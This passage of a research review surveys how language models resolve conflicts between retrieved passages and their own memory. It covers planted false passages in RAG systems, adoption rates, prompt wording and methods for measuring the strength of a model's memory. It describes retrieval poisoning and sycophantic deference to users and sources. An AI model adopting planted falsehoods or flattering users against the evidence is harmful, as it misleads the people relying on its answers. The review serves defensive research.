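In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting one particular wrong option, and varied who made the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They followed claims from the user somewhat more often than claims from a neutral third party. Telling the models that only a private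 grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference.

Other studies had similar results. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models push back less against a false statement from a textbook than against one from a friend. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models proposed answers to arithmetic problems, and the models' initial preferences had less influence when a tool supplied the proposed answer than when a user did. But the channel made little difference in an invented lookup task from *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 adopted a false record in 60 of 60 trials when it came as plain text and 57 of 60 when it came as a tool result.

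The high adoption rates in Jeripity Venkata's tests are therefore probably not due only to politeness towards the user. It is harder to predict how the rates would change in a real RAG system. Models might adopt a retrieved passage more often than the bare sentence if it looks like a textbook, and less often if it comes from an anonymous web page.

### Five tasks with the same conflict

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give independent evidence that the instruction changes which source a model uses. They started from questions with at least two acceptable answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other, whatever the wording. The model then saw a passage that agreed with its belief, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible contradiction written by GPT-4o. The passages appeared in five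 tasks:

| Task | Instruction | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | That sentence |
| Context only | Answer strictly from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | Ignore everything supplied and answer from your own belief | The model's own answer |
| Combination | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Both answers |
| RAG | Reflect all the passages, including contradictions | Both answers |

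All the tasks except extraction were multiple-choice. Contradictions did little harm to extraction, where the model only had to copy. In the memory-only task, every model gave its own answer much less often when the passage contradicted it:

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
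| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.2's score fell 55.5 points when it was given a plausible passage and told to ignore it. Because the models held different beliefs, the number of questions ranged from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so their results aren't directly comparable.

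Sun and colleagues agree with Jeripity Venkata that the task affects whether a model answers from the passage or from memory, and that an own-knowledge instruction often fails to make a model ignore the passage. They disagree about how well the instructions work. Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to only 5 of 100 questions under the own-knowledge instruction, a far smaller effect than the one on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata, unlike Sun and colleagues, warned the model that the document might contain errors. The plausible contradictions Sun and colleagues used were also genuine passages supporting another acceptable answer, so a model that switched answers wasn't necessarily accepting a falsehood.

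The studies also disagree about how well models follow an instruction to use only the context. Jeripity Venkata found that models almost always followed the passage when it was a single sentence containing a name to copy. In Sun and colleagues' context-only task, every model was less accurate when the passage contradicted what it believed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the passage's answer 78.8% of the time when the passage matched its beliefs and 47.2% when the passage plausibly contradicted them. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points when the contradiction was implausible. A model can therefore ignore a planted passage even when the operator has told it to use nothing else, particularly if the passage is far-fetched or the answer requires some inference.

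Asking a model to report disagreements didn't work well either. In the RAG task, which paired an agreeing passage with a plausible contradiction, Mistral-7B, both OLMo2 models and Qwen2.5-7B chose both correct options and no others at most 1.3% of the time. More forceful wording had mixed effects. Changing "Try to answer" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score across the context-only, memory-only, combination and RAG tasks from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

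### When asking the model to check backfires

An operator worried about poisoned documents might add an instruction to verify the passage before answering. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that this can raise adoption of false answers. They used dated questions about news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one without an answer. Their main prompts differed in what they asked the model to do with the passage:

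- The baseline prompt asked for the answer the model believed correct, using both the passage and its own knowledge.
- The verification prompt asked it to check that the passage was sufficient, consistent and relevant, and then to use it as the primary basis for the answer or abstain.
- The warning prompt said that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave the model's own knowledge priority.

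The table shows how often models adopted the false answer on roughly 1,825 questions about events before their training cutoffs. The last column combines Lai and Huang's separate rates for questions the model could and couldn't answer closed-book.

| Model | Baseline | Verification | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% |
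| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% |

A fluent false passage can pass the check by being sufficient, consistent and relevant. The prompt then gives it priority over the model's own knowledge. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline prompt but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, under the verification prompt. The verification prompt also made models too cautious with true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these dropped from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained.

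Lai and Huang tested the priority rule separately from the check, using a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check. They tried it on 902 questions about later events, which the models mostly couldn't answer from memory. Adoption rose to about 97% for all five models. Adding the check lowered it by 17.5 points for Llama but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The priority rule probably caused most of the rise in adoption, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

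The warning prompt worked much better on the earlier events than on the later ones. The verification prompt turned 552 of GPT-5.1's correct baseline answers into false ones, and the warning prompt restored 546 of them. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point for every model. On the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers under the warning prompt, compared with 82.3% under the baseline prompt.

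The ranking of models depends on the prompt. o4-mini adopted the fewest false answers of any model in the table under the baseline prompt, but only GPT-4.1 Mini adopted more under the verification prompt. Jeripity Venkata's study also tested DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek adopted the false answer more often than Llama under the own-knowledge instruction (63 questions against 41). DeepSeek adopted it less often than Llama with Lai and Huang's warning prompt (53% against 64%), so neither ranking can be generalized to the two model families.

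Lai and Huang used Gemini 3 Flash both to write the passages and to label the replies, and no human checked the labels. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with 92% of the labels in a balanced sample of 200. Errors at that rate couldn't produce a rise as large as o4-mini's 53 points, but they make small differences between models less certain.

Rewording the prompt won't always change what a model does with a document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models only to summarise documents, so the models' own beliefs should not have mattered. Every model reported claims it disagreed with less faithfully than claims it agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points under a direct prompt. Adding a helpful-assistant system prompt changed this gap by no more than five points for almost every model. Many of the documents made unsafe or socially sensitive claims,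 so the gap may be smaller for ordinary facts such as a film's director.

### Testing the framing

To test whether the prompt caused the model to ignore the planted passage, an operator can rerun the failed question with the same passages in the same order and change only the instruction. It is useful to compare the normal prompt with one that tells the model to use only the documents and one that tells it to use its own knowledge. A fourth run should keep the normal prompt but replace the planted passage with a true one. The planted text should stay where the production system puts it, whether that is the user's message or a tool result. A closed-book run, with no passages, shows whether the model has its own answer to the question.

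If the model ignores the planted passage under the normal prompt but adopts it under the document-only instruction, the normal prompt's wording is at least part of why it ignored the passage. If it ignores the passage under both, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the passage itself or the text beside it. If it adopts the passage under the normal prompt but answers correctly under the own-knowledge instruction, it has the knowledge to reject the passage, but the normal prompt doesn't lead it to use that knowledge.

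The true-passage run checks whether a prompt makes the model reject everything. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts meant to make models defer less to users also made them less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four GPT and Claude models).

One question can mislead, so the comparison should cover a set of them. Since every question appears under both instructions, the tester can count $b$, the questions on which the model adopts the planted answer only under the new instruction, and $c$, those on which it does so only under the old one. The change in the adoption rate over $N$ questions is

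$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Lai and Huang used McNemar's test, which checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. If the instruction made no difference, each of the $b+c$ changed questions would be equally likely to go either way. Suppose adoption rises from 40 to 52 of 100 questions, with 15 questions changing to the planted answer and 3 changing away from it. The exact two-sided p-value is about 0.008. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give about 0.09 and could hide a real effect.

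The tester should also run the versions close together in time, ideally alternating between them. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Claude Opus 5's adoption rate in the tool-result condition fell from 14 of 24 trials to 7 of 24 between runs four days apart. A tester who had used a different instruction in each run could have mistaken that drop for an effect of the wording.

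## What the model already knows

Telling a model to answer from its own knowledge can show that it has an answer, but not how firmly it has stored that answer. Firmness matters because the stored answer competes with the one in the passage. Jeripity Venkata's popularity gradient suggested that this was true of five 2026 models, but it relied on page views, which are only a stand-in for memory. Other researchers have measured memory more directly, using the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives without the passage, or how consistently it repeats that answer.

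### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule, written in log-odds, gives a simple picture of the competition:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{passage})}{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{passage})}=\log\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{stored})}+\log\frac{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{planted})}{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{stored})}$$

The first term on the right is the model's preference between the two answers before it saw the passage. The second is how much more likely the passage would be if the planted answer were true than if the stored answer were. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same sum to model how adding examples to a prompt changes a model's behaviour.

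Suppose a model asked who runs OpenAI gives Sam Altman a probability of 95% and Tim Cook 5%. The log-odds for Cook are ln(5/95), or −2.94. If a passage naming Cook is nine times as likely to exist when Cook has the job as when Altman does, it adds ln 9, or 2.20. The total is −0.75, or 32% for Cook, so the model still answers Altman. A model with a weaker memory might start with 60% for Altman and 40% for Cook. The same passage would then raise the log-odds for Cook from −0.41 to 1.79, or 86%, and the model would answer Cook.

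Nobody knows the factor of nine in practice. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which compares language models with an ideal Bayesian observer, points out that the observer can't respond to a bare statement without assuming something about the source's reliability.

The bigger problem is that models don't give their prior preference its full weight. Kawada and Kellis fitted a version of the equation in which a number $w$ multiplies the first term:

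$$\text{final log-odds}=w\times\text{prior log-odds}+\text{effect of the evidence}$$

A Bayesian has $w=1$. On arithmetic problems, nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. With $w=0.4$, the same passage would give Cook a probability of 73% against the strong memory and 88% against the weak one. The strong memory still lowers Cook's probability, but no longer by enough to keep the remembered answer ahead. These percentages are only illustrations, because the weights for factual questions may differ from those for arithmetic.

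Kawada and Kellis also tested models on logic problems where they had correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked only to check it. When asked to solve the same problems, the models adopted the rejected solution 93% to 100% of the time. Bayes' rule is therefore only an analogy here. It correctly predicts that stronger memories are harder to override and that a planted answer succeeds more easily if the model already partly favours it, but it doesn't predict how large these effects are.

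### Scores for passages and for subjects

Adoption is a yes-or-no outcome, so it misses a passage that takes a model from 95% sure to 55% sure. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two graded measures. The first, the persuasion score, applies to a passage $c$ and a question $q$ about an entity $e$, such as a person or a country:

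$$\psi(c,q(e))=\sum_a P_c(a)\,\log\frac{P_c(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $a$. $P_c(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ with the passage in the prompt, and $P_0(a)$ is the probability without that passage. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, and it is zero when the passage does not change them. Suppose Cook and Altman are the only possible answers. If a passage raises the probability of Cook from 5% to 80%, the score is 1.91 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If it raises the probability from 40% to 80%, the score is only 0.33 nats.

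The second measure, the susceptibility score, averages persuasion over many passages to show how easily context changes the model's answer about one entity:

$$\chi(q(e))=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q(e))=I(C;A\mid q(E)=q(e))$$

This is the mutual information between the passage $C$ and the answer $A$, or how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Du and colleagues define the denominator $P_0(a)$ as an average over contexts, and the second equation holds only for that average. Using the closed-book distribution instead still gives a sensible measure of change, but its mean will be at least as large as the mutual information and usually larger.

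A passage can also score high on persuasion without the model adopting its answer, for example by moving the model from a confident answer to "I don't know". Du and colleagues compared the score with the model's actual replies. For 59% of the open question types, but only 34% of the yes-or-no ones, passages whose answer the model repeated scored significantly higher than those that left its original answer in place.

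One study used Pythia, a series of open models whose training text is public, to test whether context changes a model's answers less when the questions are about familiar entities. For each of 122 question types, it compared 50 real entities with 50 that GPT-4 had invented. On open questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real entities on 73 of the 122 types. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, presumably because it had stored too little about the real entities.

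Familiarity explains only part of the variation. The correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity appeared near its answer in the training text was −0.23. The clearer pattern was that very common entities were seldom highly susceptible, while rare ones could be either susceptible or not. Du and colleagues also looked only at the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word), which doesn't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

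### Confidence and implausible values

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the effect of confidence on commercial models. All of those models are now old, so the rates are history, but the design is still useful. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer by degrees. Some altered documents contradicted a correct memory, while some unaltered ones contradicted a wrong memory:

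| Model | False document, correct memory: gave document's answer | False document, correct memory: kept memory | True document, wrong memory: gave document's answer | True document, wrong memory: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
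| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

The remaining replies gave neither answer. The study's summary gives lower figures for the same models, with a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the adoption rates in the first column. The summary's figures are half as large for every model and in both directions, which suggests that it divides by the total number of conflicts, including those with false documents and those with true ones.

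For the three models with available token probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3), Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. Adoption fell as confidence rose in all six subject areas, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. Even at the steepest slope, going from almost no confidence to near certainty would lower adoption by only about 45 points, so confident models could still adopt many false answers.

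Raw confidence is a poor way to compare models. Llama-3 had the highest average confidence of the three models, 0.73, but answered only 23% of the questions correctly without a document. GPT-4o averaged 0.68 and answered 47% correctly.

Models also adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. GPT-4o's remembered dose was wrong, but its training had evidently taught it enough about plausible doses to reject the extreme values. A wrong closed-book answer therefore doesn't rule out memory as the reason a model ignored a passage.

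Claude Opus adopted the false value 30% less often than GPT-4o when the errors were the same size. GPT-4o also accepted a plausible invented name, "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not the implausible "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

### Wrong memories and true documents

The values in the last column of the table are small for every model, so the models seldom kept a wrong answer from memory when they had a true document. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) found the same on a larger scale in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They used six question-answering datasets, selected the questions that a model had answered wrongly without a document, and then gave it a genuine passage with the right answer. Llama-2-7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B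 in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, about a fifth of the two models' replies were wrong in some other way.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that ignored documents are not a significant practical problem. That may be right for trusted documents, but we can infer little from it about planted ones. They chose questions that the model gets wrong, so it was guessing on many of them, and a guess is easy to displace. A planted passage often has to displace a correct answer, which the model is likely to have stored better.

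Their most useful finding is that a model was more likely to keep its own wrong answer when that answer appeared somewhere in the passage, by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 2.1 to 10.0 for Mixtral. For example, when asked who was the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, a model answered Beyoncé from memory. It gave the same answer when shown a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests.

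That comparison alone could just mean that passages with two candidate names are harder to read. So Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". The rate at which Llama-2-7B kept its wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0% on the SQuAD dataset and from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions. Hiding the wrong answer where it occurred naturally lowered the rate by less than two points and didn't make the replies more accurate overall. Some of the models' mistakes were probably plain misreadings.

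The same pull could also protect a correct memory from a planted passage, though that study used no planted passages. A planted passage that mentions the true answer in order to deny it gives the model a copy of the answer it already favours. This would fit Zou and colleagues' acetate case, where GPT-3.5 gave the true name when shown a passage that claimed the name had changed. An investigator should therefore search the whole prompt, including the planted passage, for the model's closed-book answer.

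### Size, frequency and wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the widest recent survey of what makes models favour memory over the prompt. They repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. As a check, they also tested five other kinds of fact, such as a book's author or a company's founder.

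Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, partly because small models have memorised fewer facts. The rank correlation between size and memory use was 0.53 across all the models and kinds of fact. Without any false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When such a model repeats a false author, the false statement hasn't overridden a memorised answer. The models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so on those questions a false statement usually contradicted a fact the model had memorised.

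How often a country's name appears in ordinary text also mattered, though less reliably. Memory use rose clearly with the country's frequency in 17 of the 31 models, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations: these models trained on so much text that they stored even rare countries well, or the word counts don't match Qwen3's training data. Countries are also a narrow test of rarity, since even an obscure one is better known than most of the films and books in Jeripity Venkata's questions, so her result for less famous subjects and the flat result for Qwen3 could both be right.

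Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered average memory use across the six kinds of fact by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

Wording mattered more than any of this. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time when the prompt ended in a question and 95.0% of the time when it ended "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. Depending on the wording, the same model can appear to have no useful memory or to be almost immune to the false statement. The abstract puts the largest swing at 80 percentage points, but the largest in the results is 95.

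These prompts differ from those in a working RAG system. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the markup that chat models normally receive, and allowed ten tokens for the reply. This treats all the models the same way, but it tests the chat models under conditions that their developers didn't train them for.

### What resistance costs

Measuring resistance only with false passages would rank a model that ignored every document first. That model would adopt no planted answers, but it would also keep every mistake and outdated fact from its training, so the operator would have no reason to retrieve anything.

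ClashEval avoids the problem by testing both directions equally. Its accuracy score is the average of two rates from the earlier table: how often a model keeps a correct memory when the document is false, and how often it accepts a true document when its memory is wrong. A model that always copies the document would score 50%, and so would one that always ignores it. Llama-3 scored 50.0%, GPT-3.5 53.9%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%. Claude Opus rejected far more false documents than GPT-4o did and accepted true ones as often, so a more resistant model isn't necessarily worse at accepting corrections.

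Making a given model more resistant is a different matter. Wu and colleagues tried a correction for the three models with token probabilities. It ranked the model's confidence in the closed-book answer among all its closed-book answers, did the same for the answer with the document, and kept whichever ranked higher. The figures below are twice the published ones, so that they match the earlier table:

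| Model | False document adopted: before | False document adopted: after | True correction refused: before | True correction refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 21.4% | 4.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 22.0% | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.8% | 22.2% | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only because half of the conflicts involved a false document. With the correction, GPT-4o adopts 39.4 fewer of every 100 false documents but also refuses 12.8 more of every 100 true ones. These effects cancel out when about 25% of conflicts involve a false document. In an ordinary company archive, most conflicts probably arise because something has changed since the model's training, so the correction could do more harm than good there.

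Adding documents has a similar drawback. When Wu and colleagues supplied five documents instead of one, GPT-4o adopted false values 20 points less often and used true corrections only 3.5 points less often. Claude Opus lost more than it gained, because its adoption of false values fell by 5 points and its use of corrections fell by 12.

Whether to trust a source also depends on how much the model knows. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for the reliability $\bar r$ at which consulting a source starts to pay:

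$$\bar r=\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

$G$ is the model's accuracy without a source, $P^+$ its accuracy when the source gives a correct answer, and $P^-$ its accuracy when the source gives a wrong one. From ClashEval's figures, GPT-4o's values are roughly 0.47 for $G$, 0.94 for $P^+$, and 0.15 for $P^-$, assuming it never answers correctly when both its memory and the document are wrong. Its break-even reliability is then 0.40. The figure is 0.29 for Claude Opus, which had similar accuracy without a source but was misled less often by false documents.

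If GPT-4o had answered 90% of the questions correctly without retrieval and handled conflicts the same way, it would have needed a source that was right almost 90% of the time. The same collection can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, as Kawada and Kellis found in their own experiments. A poisoned collection can lower accuracy more for a newer model that gets more answers right on its own, unless that model also keeps those answers more often when retrieved text contradicts them.

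### Testing the strength of a memory

A single closed-book answer doesn't reveal whether the model knew it or guessed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured the difference by asking each question in seven paraphrased forms and grouping the answers that agreed. If group $i$ contains $N_i$ of the $n$ answers, the strength of the memory is the negative entropy:

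$$S=\sum_i \frac{N_i}{n}\log\frac{N_i}{n}$$

Seven matching answers give 0, the maximum. With natural logarithms, a six-to-one split gives −0.41, a four-to-three split gives −0.68, and seven different answers give −1.95. Li and colleagues' strongest category, from −0.25 to 0, therefore contains only questions on which all seven answers matched.

They then showed each model one sentence contradicting its answer and had it choose between its own answer, the sentence's answer and "Uncertain". All six models kept their own answer more often when the memory was stronger. These are the overall results on Natural Questions:

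| Model | Own answer | Sentence's answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4% | 59.9% | 13.7% |
| ChatGPT | 19.5% | 75.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0% | 56.4% | 41.6% |

On PopQA, whose subjects are less well known, GPT-4 kept its answer only 13.3% of the time. Strength of memory doesn't explain the differences between models, though. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memories of the six but kept its own answer second most often. Claude 3.5 had strong memories, but when it didn't adopt the planted answer, it mostly answered "Uncertain".

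Operators can run the same test on a production system. They ask the model each targeted question closed-book seven to ten times, either paraphrasing it or setting the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary. They group the answers by meaning, because "Altman" and "Sam Altman" are the same answer, and record the most common answer's share as the question's consistency. They then ask the question once more with the normal prompt and the planted passage. Finally, they sort the questions into three or four bins by consistency and plot how often the model adopts the planted answer in each bin. If adoption falls steadily as consistency rises, a firmly stored answer is a likely cause of the ignored passages. If adoption stays flat, it makes more sense to examine the prompt or the passage.

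The passages should all be of one kind, with planted answers of similar plausibility, or the plot may reflect differences between passages instead. Each bin also needs enough questions. With 40 in a bin and an adoption rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 points, so a drop of 10 points between two such bins could easily be chance. The tester should compare two models bin by bin, since one may have more questions in the high-consistency bins.

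*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) adds a useful check by giving the model its own closed-book answer as the only passage and asking the question again. Some models changed their answer even then, which suggests that the memory was never firm. The study discarded those questions.

Consistency measures how strongly a model holds an answer, even a false one. The tester therefore adds a second line to the plot, showing how often the model accepts a true passage on questions it consistently gets wrong. If, as consistency rises, acceptance of true passages falls as fast as adoption of false ones, the model is just favoring its learned answers over the passages. If only adoption of false passages falls, something else is protecting its answers, such as a better ability to judge which values are plausible.

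## How the passage is written and what stands beside it

A model may repeat a false claim from one passage but ignore the same claim in another. Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about which outcome is normal. In a 2021 experiment, models often kept the answer they had already learned, but in a 2023 experiment with more coherent passages, they nearly always gave it up.

### One swapped name

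In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, each with a passage containing the answer. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different one of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in World War I.

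The model was Google's T5, which they had fine-tuned on Natural Questions to answer from one retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies giving the original answer and $p_s$ the share giving the substitute.

| Questions | Memorization ratio |
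|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in fine-tuning | 29.5% |
| New questions, answer seen in fine-tuning | 27.1% |
| New questions, answer not seen in fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles | 9.3% |

The ratio leaves out replies that gave neither answer. T5 gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time, so roughly three replies in ten gave something else. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these and found that 19 gave an invented answer that wasn't in the passage. A planted passage can therefore keep the user from getting the right answer even when the model doesn't repeat the planted one.

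Most of the resistance seems to come from fine-tuning, since it almost vanished for answers that T5 hadn't seen at that stage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the test with more realistic substitutes, taken from datasets that list alternative answers to the same question, and also reported a lower ratio for unseen answers. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% for the 60-million-parameter T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter one.

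### A passage written from scratch

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* tested eight chat models from 2023. Each model answered a question closed-book and wrote background supporting its answer. The researchers then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that the passage supported that answer. Each chat model then chose between its original answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain".

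The researchers also tested the same models on the background text with names swapped. In their example, the altered text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They usually gave up those answers when shown the passages written from scratch. With two such passages in the prompt and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8%, depending on the model.

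The same models were given both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain this gap. But the passages differed in more than coherence. The swapped text was originally an argument for the model's own answer and still contained details that pointed to it, such as the Washington Monument. The new passage had details that supported the other answer. The gap may come from the contradictory details, the amount of support, or both.

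Bad grammar is unlikely to explain why models ignore swapped passages. Human readers rated 84% of Longpre and colleagues' same-type swaps as grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences were also name swaps, but a single sentence has little room for leftover clues to the original name. Most models in that study nearly always adopted the false answer. This suggests that the details around the swapped name matter more than the swap itself, although the models were also much newer than those Longpre and colleagues tested.

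Comparing the 2021 and 2023 figures directly makes less sense, because T5 had been trained on some of the test questions, while the chat models had general training and an instruction to use the evidence. The 2023 figures also combine replies that followed a false passage with replies that followed a true one. The opposing passage could be true when the model's memory was wrong, and GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong closed-book, so many of the replies that followed the passage were corrections.

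Models may ignore a planted answer because it doesn't fit the question. Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, such as an organisation in place of a date. When they replaced a number with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, but seldom when it hadn't seen the answer in fine-tuning. In the 2023 study, researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a coherent passage. Most involved common sense that was hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the remembered answer. It therefore helps to check that the ignored passage states the planted answer.

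### When the prompt holds both sides

A real prompt usually contains several passages that may contradict each other. Researchers call such a contradiction an inter-context conflict. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* varied how many passages supported the model's remembered answer and how many opposed it. The percentages in this table of its PopQA results cover only replies that chose either the remembered answer or the opposing one. The last column is 100% minus the published memorization ratio.

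| Model | One passage each: kept memory | One agreeing, two opposing: kept memory | Two agreeing, one opposing: gave the opposing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 50.3% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.7% | 49.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.4% | 34.6% | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT | 43.0% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 52.3% | 32.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 58.4% | 21.6% | 27.1% |
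| PaLM 2 | 56.8% | 15.8% | 30.1% |

The study concludes that the models have a strong "confirmation bias" towards passages that agree with their memory, partly because ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time when it saw only opposing passages and 43.0% of the time when it saw one passage on each side. But with one passage on each side, a model with no preference would keep its answer half the time. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B did so less than half the time, and the average across the eight models was 54%.

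The outnumbered passages give a better test. If memory made no difference, a model would follow a lone passage equally often whether the passage agreed with its memory or opposed it. GPT-4 followed a lone agreeing passage 50.3% of the time and a lone opposing passage only 9.0%, so it clearly favoured its memory, as did Vicuna-33B. PaLM 2 and Llama-2-70B followed lone opposing passages slightly more often than agreeing ones. Some of GPT-4's preference may be for familiar wording, because it had written the agreeing background text itself.

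All eight models usually sided with the majority, or at worst split evenly. One true passage can therefore greatly reduce adoption of a planted fact, even if the model isn't sure of the answer, and two can nearly eliminate it.

Irrelevant passages matter less, but not for every model. With one passage on each side, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from one to three reduced how often Llama-2-7B gave the opposing answer from 33.6% to 27.8%, and raised how often it drew its answer from the irrelevant text from 2.6% to 13.1%. ChatGPT's replies hardly changed.

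### Repetition or independent support

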